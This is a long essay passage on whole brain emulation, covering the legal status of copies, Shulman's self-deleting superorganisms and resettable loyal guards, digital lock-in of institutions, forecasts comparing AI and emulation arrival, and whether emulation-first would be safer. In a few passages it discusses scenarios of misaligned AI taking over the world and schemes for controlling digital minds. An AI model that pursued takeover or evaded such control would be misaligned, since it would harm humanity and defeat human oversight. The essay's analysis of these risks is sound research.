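Hanson is right about the wage an employer pays. If competition has pushed it down to the running cost, nothing is left over for anyone to take. But legal status matters a lot if something keeps wages above that cost. In the earlier example of a treaty that limits copying, each copy earns $20,000 a year more than it costs. With a billion copies, ownership law would decide who received $20 trillion a year.

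Legal status could also overturn one of the more distinctive forecasts in Hanson's book, that most emulations will be temporary copies deleted after a short task. At $20,000 a year, running a copy for an hour costs about $2.30. If the law entitled every copy to a retirement, perhaps at a thousandth of the working speed, as Hanson suggested, each retirement would cost $20 a year at current prices, or about $70 in total if computing prices halve every two years. An hour's work would then cost about thirty times as much, and few people would make a copy for it. A copy that works for a year would cost hardly any more than before. So the claim that most predictions hold under any legal arrangement is fair for wages and growth, but not for how long most emulations live.

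Caplan expects the law to start by treating emulations as property. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves", because most people wouldn't see them as human and legal systems would follow public opinion. At first, humans would also choose which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Bostrom's view is similar, according to *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes on his book. He thought digital workers might be much like slaves even if the law didn't call them that, and that employers might select them for liking it.

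Whether copies start out as property or as persons, that status could reinforce itself. If copies are property, their owners have money to spend on lobbying, while the copies can't own anything, sue or vote. If copies are persons, they can vote for their own protection, and their numbers grow every month. But Hanson's argument about subsistence wages implies that owners of ordinary copies would lose little by freeing them. Owners of well-trained template files would lose much more, because those files are scarce even when the copies aren't, so these owners are the most likely to resist.

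In 1994, Hanson advised against treating uploads as property. Sharply segregated groups, including slaves, have often rebelled, whereas groups who trade and live together seldom do. The risk of rebellion could therefore undo an early law that made uploads property. Competition between countries could too, but it may also favour ownership. Volunteers for a scan that destroys the brain have good reason to go where the law protects them, though once the files exist, anyone who wants to exploit the files has equally good reason to send them to a country without that protection.

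If copies are recognised as persons, someone could win an election by copying voters. Participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* considered giving each family of copies a single vote and a fixed share of public income, so that a family that made more copies would only divide its own share more thinly. But copies diverge, and some will want to leave their family. Families will split to gain votes if copies can leave freely, but relatives can abuse copies who aren't allowed to leave. One participant proposed an annual quota for departures, linked to economic growth. Another pointed out that any such system needs an authority strong enough to enforce it. Hanson's simpler proposal is to hold the whole family responsible for what any copy does. He expects families to police themselves to protect their reputations.

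### Sandberg on the ethics of emulation

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) asks how people should treat emulations while nobody knows whether they have feelings. For animals he proposes a principle of analogy, under which people may do to a virtual animal only what would be acceptable with a real one. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that it would also be better to assume that emulated people deserve rights, and that researchers would owe a duty of care to flawed early versions. This matters because modellers will probably produce many damaged minds before a healthy one. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of the paper, also raises the question of what it means to end one copy of a person while others are still running.

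Sandberg also worried that anyone with access to the computer running an emulation could erase, alter or copy it without leaving a trace. He suggested strict privacy, encryption, tamper-resistant hardware, and a legal right for emulated people to own or control the machines they run on, since those machines are in effect their bodies.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, objects that the officials who enforced such rights would be as self-interested and ill-informed as everyone else. He imagines a genie who offers to give a frozen embryo a good life, but who would also give a man a device that can alter the child's mind or kill the child. Accepting would be harmless if everyone acted justly, but monstrous if everyone were a sadist. The real world is in between, so he concludes that creating an emulation is acceptable only to the extent that institutions give people selfish reasons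 to protect it. He therefore prefers competition to a single regulator. Emulations would pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose their citizenship, and could leave a bad protector for a better one.

Competition of this kind works less well for software than for people. A person who escapes an abusive employer leaves no one behind, but an emulation that moves to a safer computer may leave an identical copy on the old one. An emulation whose wages barely cover its running cost also has little to spend on protection. Chomanski's scheme looks strongest before the scan, when a living person who expects to wake up as the emulation can still refuse to go ahead and, as he notes, could hire an agency in advance.

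Tamper-resistant hardware might last better than either kind of institution, because it could become a technical standard. If most computers that run emulations keep their operators out, anyone who wants to read or edit minds has to build separate machines, but if most let operators in, later reformers have to get everyone to change. In an economy that doubled every month, the original computers would be less than 2 per cent of the total after six months. But new machines have to work with old ones, so a standard can long outlast the first machines, as a railway gauge outlasts the original rails. This gives some support to the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes emulation, which argues in its *Ethics Framework* that people must settle questions of identity, moral status and responsibility before the technology matures.

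### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition could produce very durable loyalty. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group can save a worker's state when she is fresh, start a copy for each short task, and delete it when the task is done. These copies would never rest, while an ordinary emulation might rest for half of each day. Shulman thought the method could multiply productivity several times for tasks that take less than an hour.

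The group could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. It would profit more easily from what it learned, because copies with the same aims wouldn't undercut one another on wages.

Few people today would want to live like this, but Shulman's argument requires only a few who would. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might think deletion was death and accept it anyway, as soldiers do for their country. Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to encourage loyalty among them. If she were about to become two copies and cared equally about both, she would want them to care about each other.

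Once wages are close to the cost of running an emulation, more productive superorganisms would outbid emulations that live on their wages and insist on continuing to exist. A government could forbid superorganisms, but Shulman expected countries that allowed them to outgrow those that didn't. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. If a first strike would win a war but retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of the attackers, individuals would be horrified, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

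Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property and contracts can achieve most of this more easily. Before being copied, a mind can agree that the copy will end when its money runs out, and the copy need not be devoted to anyone. Shared values are also hard to maintain. The parts of a brain share more aims than the members of a species do, and teams share more than nations, which suggests that the difficulty grows with size. A group that keeps restarting from one saved mind will also adapt badly, because copies that have learned different jobs may be unable to combine what they know.

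Hanson's argument is persuasive for ordinary business, where a court can enforce the contract if a copy changes its mind an hour before deletion. It is less persuasive for an army, or for the police who would carry out the court's order, because there may be nobody above them to make them comply. Police and armies could also decide whether every other early choice lasts.

Shulman expects such control to be stable mainly because resets stop small changes from adding up. If a million guards each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming disloyal on any working day and served continuously for ten years, about 306,000 of them would have turned by the end. If their commander instead replaced them every night with fresh copies of the same saved guard, only about 100 would turn on any one day, and they would be gone by the next morning. Shulman imagined as many as one such guard for every resident. He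 pointed out that they could uphold a liberal constitution as effectively as a permanent tyranny. Two countries that distrusted each other could also enforce a treaty by sending joint teams of such inspectors, who would be reset to a saved state before they could pass on any secrets.

The calculation assumes that the guards fail independently, which is doubtful for identical minds. An argument or trick that wins over one guard would probably win over every other guard who heard it on the same day. A saved guard also goes out of date. After ten years she knows nothing about the latest weapons or current law, so somebody has to brief her every morning or train a new version, and whoever does that can change what the guards believe. Resets therefore move the danger of disloyalty from the guards to the much smaller group of people who manage the saved copies. Copies could fill that group too,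 but someone would still have to choose the first version.

### When minds can be edited or merged

In 1994, Hanson wrote that the upload era would end when people could substantially modify minds, merge copies or split off parts of them, or when someone built human-level AI at a competitive price. He found it especially hard to see beyond that point. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon similarly says that emulation is "not a stable resting point".

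If minds stay sealed against editing for even one calendar year, fast emulations would have plenty of subjective time to develop laws and customs for whole, separate persons. The people who first gain the power to edit minds may use it to protect the values they already hold, for example by making their copies more loyal or less easily bored with old traditions. If editing comes within weeks, the first owners may make those decisions before any such customs exist.

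Competition could defeat these efforts even if everybody wants to preserve their values. Shulman warned that emulations living near subsistence would feel pressure to accept changes that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered aims. Suppose each round of edits raises productivity by 2 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed change in what the mind cares about. After 100 rounds, the mind is about seven times as productive and has a 37 per cent chance of having kept its original values. A group that stopped after ten rounds would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping its values, but would be far less productive than competitors that continued. *Superintelligence 18* describes an extreme version of this worry from Bostrom's book, in which minds hand over more and more of their thinking to outside services until little distinguishes one from another and perhaps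 nothing is conscious.

Merging minds would remove Hanson's best objection to superorganisms. If copies who had learned law, engineering and Chinese could combine their knowledge in one mind, they could return to a single shared version without losing what each had learned. Merging would also cause problems for laws written for separate people, since a court would have to decide whether a mind merged from two people owed both sets of debts and had one vote or two.

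The first templates might survive as parts of later minds. If engineers learn to reuse parts of minds, they will probably start with the minds they have studied most. Most workers might then contain a piece of an early template's memory or judgement, just as modern software still contains decades-old code, even if nobody hired copies of that person any more.

### Whether digital minds make permanent lock-in possible

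Past rulers have lost control partly because they died, their successors wanted something else, and their officials changed with the times. Holden Karnofsky argued in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) that digital people could avoid these causes of change. Digital people needn't age or die, and whoever controlled their virtual world could program it to keep a particular ruler in charge, or to return to an earlier state whenever a chosen feature of the society changed.

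Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman made a more detailed case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), which covers advanced AI in general. They argued that digital storage can preserve a detailed statement of someone's values almost indefinitely, because computers can keep several copies of the same data and correct any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies of a digit has a one in a million chance of an error between checks, the chance that two are wrong at the same check and outnumber the correct one is about 3 in a trillion. An institution could then appoint digital officials who pursued those values, and replace any who strayed. With emulations, it could also store the founders themselves and restart them whenever a ruling needed interpretation.

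They thought such an institution might last for millions of years or more, but only if it was strong enough to defeat its enemies, since a richer neighbour could conquer even a government with perfect memory. Their clearest case is one in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

Those who expect competition to remove early differences are describing a world without such an institution. But competition removes some differences much faster than others. Emulations that live on their wages can lose everything as soon as a slightly cheaper worker appears. Emulations or humans who own capital lose their share of the world's wealth only as fast as others' wealth outgrows theirs. For example, a group that refuses to delete copies might therefore double its wealth every 30 days while its rivals double theirs every 27. If the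 group starts with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, it keeps a majority for about five years and takes nearly ten to fall to 1 per cent, whereas Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last only a year or two.

A majority owner is also unlikely to do nothing for five years. The group could use its wealth to ban the practices that make its rivals grow faster, and Shulman's resettable guards would make the ban much easier to enforce. An early advantage therefore only has to last long enough for its owners to bring competition under control, which would require them to own or command most of the large computing centres.

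## Is early study worth it if other advanced AI may come first?

If early choices about emulations could last for generations, they are worth thinking about before anyone has to make them. But early study helps only if it can tell us something useful about choices that are probably decades away, and if those choices are still open when emulation arrives. Another kind of advanced AI may have settled them by then.

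In his 2014 forecasting paper, Sandberg argued that people should watch for signs of emulation even if they think it improbable, because adapting to it may take decades of worldwide effort. Among the histories in his main model that produce emulation, a quarter do so by 2053 and half by 2064. If adapting takes 30 years, people would have had to start in 2023 to be ready by 2053, and they have until 2034 to start if they are to be ready by 2064.

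Some of the preparations Hanson recommended in 1994 would take a long time because they need new institutions. He wanted people to be able to exchange a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, so that they would lose less if wages collapsed. Tax rules hinder this kind of diversification by encouraging families to put most of their savings into a house. He also warned that people who could diversify might not bother, and might later demand that politicians compensate them for their losses.

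Few people are working on any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation in any capacity. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a two-day meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford, lists 21 talks. Only Hanson's was about what a society of emulations would be like. The three winning research proposals received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. One more person could make a noticeable difference in a field this small, though its size may also mean that most people who looked at the subject decided other work was more worthwhile.

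### Early work and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord made the clearest case for waiting in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future.) He argued that we see distant problems less clearly than near ones, so a researcher can easily spend ten years on the wrong danger, on the wrong part of the right one, or on something others would have done anyway. He thought that specific research done decades early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Funders can also wait, since invested money might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades.

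But Ord thought some work was worth more if done early. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens. Lasting improvements in skill or organisation pay off for longer, and a group that recruits others can grow exponentially for a while. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, although he was less sure how early it would need to start. He guessed that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same effort later. On these figures, one person could achieve a hundred times as much as another who works equally hard today.

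In emulation research, drafting an exact rule for how many votes a family of copies should have is work that goes out of date. Training a few lawyers and economists to think about workers who can be copied is more likely to keep its value. But specific research and training are hard to separate in practice. Ord accepted that some specific research has to come early, to find out whether a danger is real and to give the subject academic standing. One reader replied that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like talking about it.

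David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refiners and engine makers had built their products around. He advised people to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse and to look hard for signs of mistakes, rather than rely on better forecasting.

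Early study is worth most for decisions about emulation that can't be reversed, such as who may hold template files and whether the computers that run emulations let their operators read and edit minds. A government can change a tax on copies later, but nobody can recall a template file once it has reached a country that won't give it back.

Reversible decisions also need more frequent review than usual. If emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, a law that legislators review after one calendar year will have governed them for a thousand subjective years. The time to notice a mistake depends on which of the technologies required for emulation comes last, and it may be very short if the last step is a breakthrough in modelling.

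### The value of early work as a product

Early study of emulation pays off only if several things all happen, so its expected value is a product:

Value of early work = P(open) × P(change) × P(last) × V

P(open) is the chance that emulation arrives while people still have the choice in question. P(change) is the chance that early work changes what they choose, P(last) is the chance that the change survives into the settled society, and V is the value of a change that survives. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

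Here are two sets of invented numbers for a research programme that costs $10 million.

| | Hopeful | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is still open | 30% | 1% |
| Early work changes it | 1% | 0.1% |
| The change lasts | 20% | 5% |
| Value if it lasts | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected value | $600 million | $500,000 |

The value of $1 trillion is modest for a change to an entire economy. In the earlier example of a treaty limiting copies, ownership law determined who received $20 trillion a year. The programme returns 60 times its cost under the hopeful numbers and a twentieth of its cost under the doubtful ones.

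The two results differ by a factor of 1,200, the product of differences of 30 times in the first row, 10 times in the second and 4 times in the third. If the doubter accepted the hopeful figure for the first row alone, the expected value would rise to $15 million and the programme would be worth funding. Accepting only the second would give $5 million, and accepting only the third would give $2 million.

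Other numbers would give other results, but people disagree about these factors for different reasons. Some doubt that early work can improve anyone's choice because they think long-range forecasting is hopeless, while others doubt that the change would last because they expect competition to erase early differences. Hardly anyone denies that a lasting change would be valuable. The first factor has become more controversial as AI has improved.

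People may still have a choice about emulation if human-level AI arrives first, so the chance that the choice stays open can be higher than the chance that emulation comes first. Suppose emulation has a 5 per cent chance of coming first, and people have a 20 per cent chance of keeping the choice if it doesn't. If emulation coming first always leaves the choice open, the total chance is 5% + 95% × 20%, or 24 per cent. Someone who puts it at only 1 per cent has to believe both that AI will almost certainly come first and that it will almost certainly take the choice away.

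### Which is likely to come first?

In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. He based this on nine years of AI research, and noted that many of his colleagues disagreed. AI engineers have since partly avoided this difficulty by training large systems on data instead of working out by hand how each ability should function.

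In 2026, most forecasts put human-level AI much earlier than emulation, although they define human-level AI differently. Ord's *Broad Timelines* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that something similar would almost certainly exist by 2030. One of the later forecasts is from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord's own median is 2038 for "transformative" AI, which would double the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours.

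Even 2045 is earlier than Schons's hopeful date for a human emulation, the late 2040s. But these forecasters are very uncertain about their medians. Kokotajlo gives a 10 per cent chance that AI will take more than 25 years, and Ord's 80 per cent range runs from 3 years to 100. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ord was still giving 2038 as his median in August 2026, but couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. The forecasts also change quickly. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5.

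We can estimate the chance that emulation comes first by combining these ranges with two of the emulation forecasts. For the table, we assume that the two dates are independent and fit a smooth curve to each set of figures.

| | Emulation dates from Sandberg's main model | Emulation dates from the 2024 survey of neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's dates for AI | about 20% | about 11% |
| Kokotajlo's dates for AI | about 5% | about 2% |

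AI is more likely to come first in every case, but Ord's long tail gives emulation a better chance than a comparison of medians would suggest. Emulation's true chance of coming first is probably lower than these figures, because the two arrival dates aren't independent. If a war or a stall in chip manufacturing delayed AI until 2070, it would probably delay emulation as well.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on whether emulation could reduce the risks from AI, goes further and finds "essentially no overlap" between the dates forecast for AI and those for emulation. It forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. It adds that the emulation forecasts are generally for a model that behaves like a brain for a few seconds, and that an emulated person who could work for a month would take longer to develop.

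### What would employers want with an emulation?

If an AI system does a job for *a* dollars an hour, no employer will pay an emulation more than *a* to do it. Copying the emulation for that job then makes sense only if its hourly running cost, *r*, is below *a*.

The 2026 memo estimates that renting the H100 chips needed for one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with $40,000 as the central figure. It also estimates that the emulation might run at up to five times human speed. At the central rental price, an hour of emulated thought would then cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times what a senior professional charges. AI companies already charge only a few cents to generate a 2,000-word document. If the world has 100 million such chips by the end of 2027, as the memo assumes, 1 per cent of them could run about 50 emulations.

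Cheaper computers won't close the gap with AI, because they lower a as well as r. Engineers might instead shrink the emulation by training a smaller network to imitate it. The memo cites an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that the brain's work could take about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed biological model needs. If an emulation could run on that little computing, an hour would cost about $40, which is less than the professional charges. But according to the memo, a network trained this way probably wouldn't reproduce how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months, and AI built for the job would probably be cheaper anyway.

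If that is right, wages could still fall as Hanson forecast, since anyone can copy an AI system, but the copies wouldn't be people. Hanson wrote in 1994 that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, and that you would then have hardly any reason to work. The parts of *The Age of Em* about the habits, friendships and religion of the workforce would not apply.

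Some people would still want to be emulated to outlive their bodies. At the Foresight workshop, the researcher Jacob Cannell treated this as a separate motive from profit. At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation would cost $350 million a year, so the first customers would be extremely rich. The price would limit their number, and a society with a few thousand wealthy emulations would face very different problems from one with billions of poor ones.

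### How fast could AI finish the job?

Advanced AI that came first could also make emulation arrive sooner. AI systems could trace neurons, correct the tracing and design experiments far faster than people can, but chemical and biological processes would still take time. The memo estimates how long the remaining steps would take if human-level AI existed today and a project had about $10 billion for equipment.

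| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons work and change | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish need 1–3 months to mature |
| Emulating a mouse and comparing it with the original | 2–4 months | Every correction means another round of physical tests |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Fixing, staining and imaging the tissue |

If nothing went wrong, this would take between 7 and 20 months. According to the memo, several years is more likely than several months. One reason for caution is that scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later finds it didn't record an essential molecule can't scan the same brain again.

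Learning is the part of emulation most likely to cause a long delay. Nearly all current brain models have fixed connection strengths, so an emulation built this way might act plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. To model learning, researchers have to know how each type of synapse changes over hours and days. But imaging a synapse in enough detail to see these changes destroys the tissue, so the same synapse can't be imaged twice. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, but the memo estimates that a million on cultured neurons would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

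Common drugs that interfere with the chemistry of learning can change people's moods and memory, so even small errors in an emulation's learning rules might gradually turn it into someone noticeably different from the original. A government that had emulated a trusted judge would mind that change, though an employer might not.

If AI arrived at Ord's median date of 2038 and emulation took another five years, the first emulated person would appear in 2043, earlier than Schons expects without help from AI. People would have less time to prepare than forecasts for emulation alone suggest, and during those five years they would also be dealing with AI.

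### Who would decide?

If a misaligned AI took over the world, humans would have no decisions to make about emulation, and all earlier writing on the subject would have been wasted. If a single company or government controlled the most capable AI, a handful of people would make those decisions. If many countries had comparable systems, legislatures would probably still write the laws on emulation, with much better advice than they can get now. Participants in the Foresight Institute workshop disagreed about whether to expect one dominant AI or many.

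Even when legislatures remain in charge, the laws they have already made for AI will affect emulations. At the workshop, Robert Long, who studies AI welfare, presented emulations as an easy case when deciding which digital minds deserve moral consideration, because they are so much like us. If AI comes first, courts will have to begin with systems whose inner life, if they have any, is far harder to judge than that of emulations. A law passed with chatbots in mind that makes all software property would then apply by default to the first emulated person. A clause exempting copies of human brains would be easy to add before any exist, but owners would fight it once such copies were valuable.

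This is an example of early study that is worth doing even if AI comes first. Another is Hanson's financial advice, since he remarked in a 1994 footnote that spreading one's assets is also the right way to prepare for AI that arrives before uploads. Work on inspecting large computing centres, or on who should own a worker that anyone can copy, would also help whichever technology comes first. For such work, P(open) becomes the chance that either technology arrives while people can still choose. If the doubter in the example put this at 80 per cent and left the other numbers unchanged, the $10 million programme would be worth $40 million.

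### What the 2026 memo says $100 million would buy

The memo covers a different kind of early work, research to make emulation itself arrive sooner. According to the memo, emulations would have no role in the transition to advanced AI if companies are free to keep improving AI. Its best case for investment therefore assumes a worldwide moratorium on further AI development, during which people use existing AI to build emulations, then use the emulations to make the next step safer.

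Suppose human-level AI is ten years away. The memo's guess is that everything the field does before then would shorten the later work by only two months, because AI would redo most of it better. An extra $100 million would account for about 15 per cent of the field's spending, so it would save about nine days.

Nine days matter only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. If it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and the emulations take T months to build, then finishing Δ months sooner makes the difference with a probability of about

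h × Δ × e^(−hT)

A moratorium would last long enough anyway if it were very stable, and would still collapse too early if it were very fragile. The probability is highest when h = 1/T. If T is 12 months and Δ is 0.3 months, that maximum is 0.9 per cent. The memo uses 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be that favourable.

It then estimates a 1 per cent chance both that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree on such a moratorium, and assumes that having them in time would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The product is 0.3% × 1% × 10%, or three chances in a million. At this rate, $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.003 percentage points. The memo concludes that the investment is probably not cost-effective, but that $10 million might be, because the first few million would save the most time per dollar.

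With about 8.2 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that could kill everyone saves roughly 25,000 lives in expectation. At $100 million, that is about $4,000 per life, which most governments would consider a bargain. The memo's verdict makes sense only if other ways of spending the money on the risks from AI are much better still.

Every number in the calculation is a guess, and the result changes in proportion to each. The chance of a moratorium is especially hard to judge. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic has called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. An option to pause is much weaker than a worldwide moratorium, but if events like this raised the memo's estimate from 1 per cent to 5, the return on $100 million would match the return that the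 memo considers possibly good enough for $10 million.

The calculation leaves out the study of emulation's social effects, whose value doesn't depend on saving nine days. The memo also sets aside whether emulations would have moral status and their possible long-term role. It gives strong reason not to expect emulations to rescue us from AI, but little guidance on whether lawyers should prepare for them.

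### The argument that emulation first would be safer

In his 2017 paper comparing three routes to human-level AI, Eth argued that people should want emulation to come first. To make a safe AI from scratch, someone has to specify human values such as fairness in a form a machine can follow, and nobody knows how. An emulation of a decent person already has those values. Psychologists know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, and a brain can tolerate small errors. Eth also pointed out that the world already has seven billion minds of human intelligence, and none has taken it over.

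This last point is much less reassuring if there is a large hardware overhang when emulation arrives.

Bostrom had argued the opposite in *Superintelligence*. AI designed from scratch will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so people have to survive its arrival whatever comes before it. Developing emulation first would mean going through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose the arrival of AI carries a risk r of catastrophe if humans build it, and r′ if emulations do, while the arrival of emulation carries a risk e. Then emulation first is safer if

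e + (1 − e) × r′ < r

If r is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent, r′ has to be below about 16 per cent. Emulations would therefore have to make the second transition at least a fifth less dangerous.

Eth thought emulations could help make advanced AI safe. People would choose intelligent and ethical candidates to emulate, and the emulations could work on the problem at high speed. If AI systems can learn values from human feedback, emulations could supply far more of it than people can. He also cited Hanson's forecast that most emulations would be more patient, careful and law-abiding than people are now. But he acknowledged that in Hanson's economy the market would choose who got copied, and that harsh competition could lead firms to neglect safety. His argument is strongest for a small group of emulations working under public control before a competitive economy develops.

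The 2026 memo disputes the premise that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and they will have tested the model far more thoroughly. Nobody knows how a good person would behave as an emulation, and making her much more intelligent would change her more than any drug does.

Participants in the 2023 Foresight workshop set three conditions for hurrying emulation: AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up considerably, and the effort must not create other dangers. One speaker, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years, and thought that scanning one could take a year and cost less than $100 million. As of 2026, nobody has a complete wiring map of even a mouse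 brain. The first two conditions look harder to meet now than they did at the time of the workshop.

### Knowing only part of the brain

The third condition may be the hardest to meet. Emulation research also reveals how the brain produces intelligence, and engineers could use a partial understanding to build a new kind of AI long before anyone could copy a whole person. Eth calls this neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's design without copying any individual. He agreed with Bostrom that it is the most dangerous of the three routes, because it would be as messy as a brain, and so hard to analyse or correct, but wouldn't inherit a particular person's compassion.

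Suppose, in the earlier example, that emulations would halve the risk from AI to 10 per cent. If the push for emulation succeeds, the total risk is 14.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without it. But if there is a one in four chance that the push produces neuromorphic AI instead, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total becomes 25% × 40% + 75% × 14.5%, or about 21 per cent, so the push no longer reduces the risk.

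The memo argues that this worry is exaggerated. It finds that neuroscience has contributed almost nothing to AI in the past five years, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. But that estimate is an average, and the worry is about an unlikely breakthrough that changes what kind of AI people build. Some investors are looking for such a breakthrough. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a Forbes article, describes a group in Emeryville, California, that plans to record the brain activity of mice as they navigate mazes, and later of monkeys and humans, and use what it learns to build a new kind of AI.

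Eth favoured developing tools that help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI. Emulation needs accurate detail about how neurons behave, whereas neuromorphic AI needs an understanding of the principles, so he recommended work on tiny recording probes. But good recordings are useful to both, as the plans in Emeryville suggest, and researchers can't control who uses the recordings they publish.
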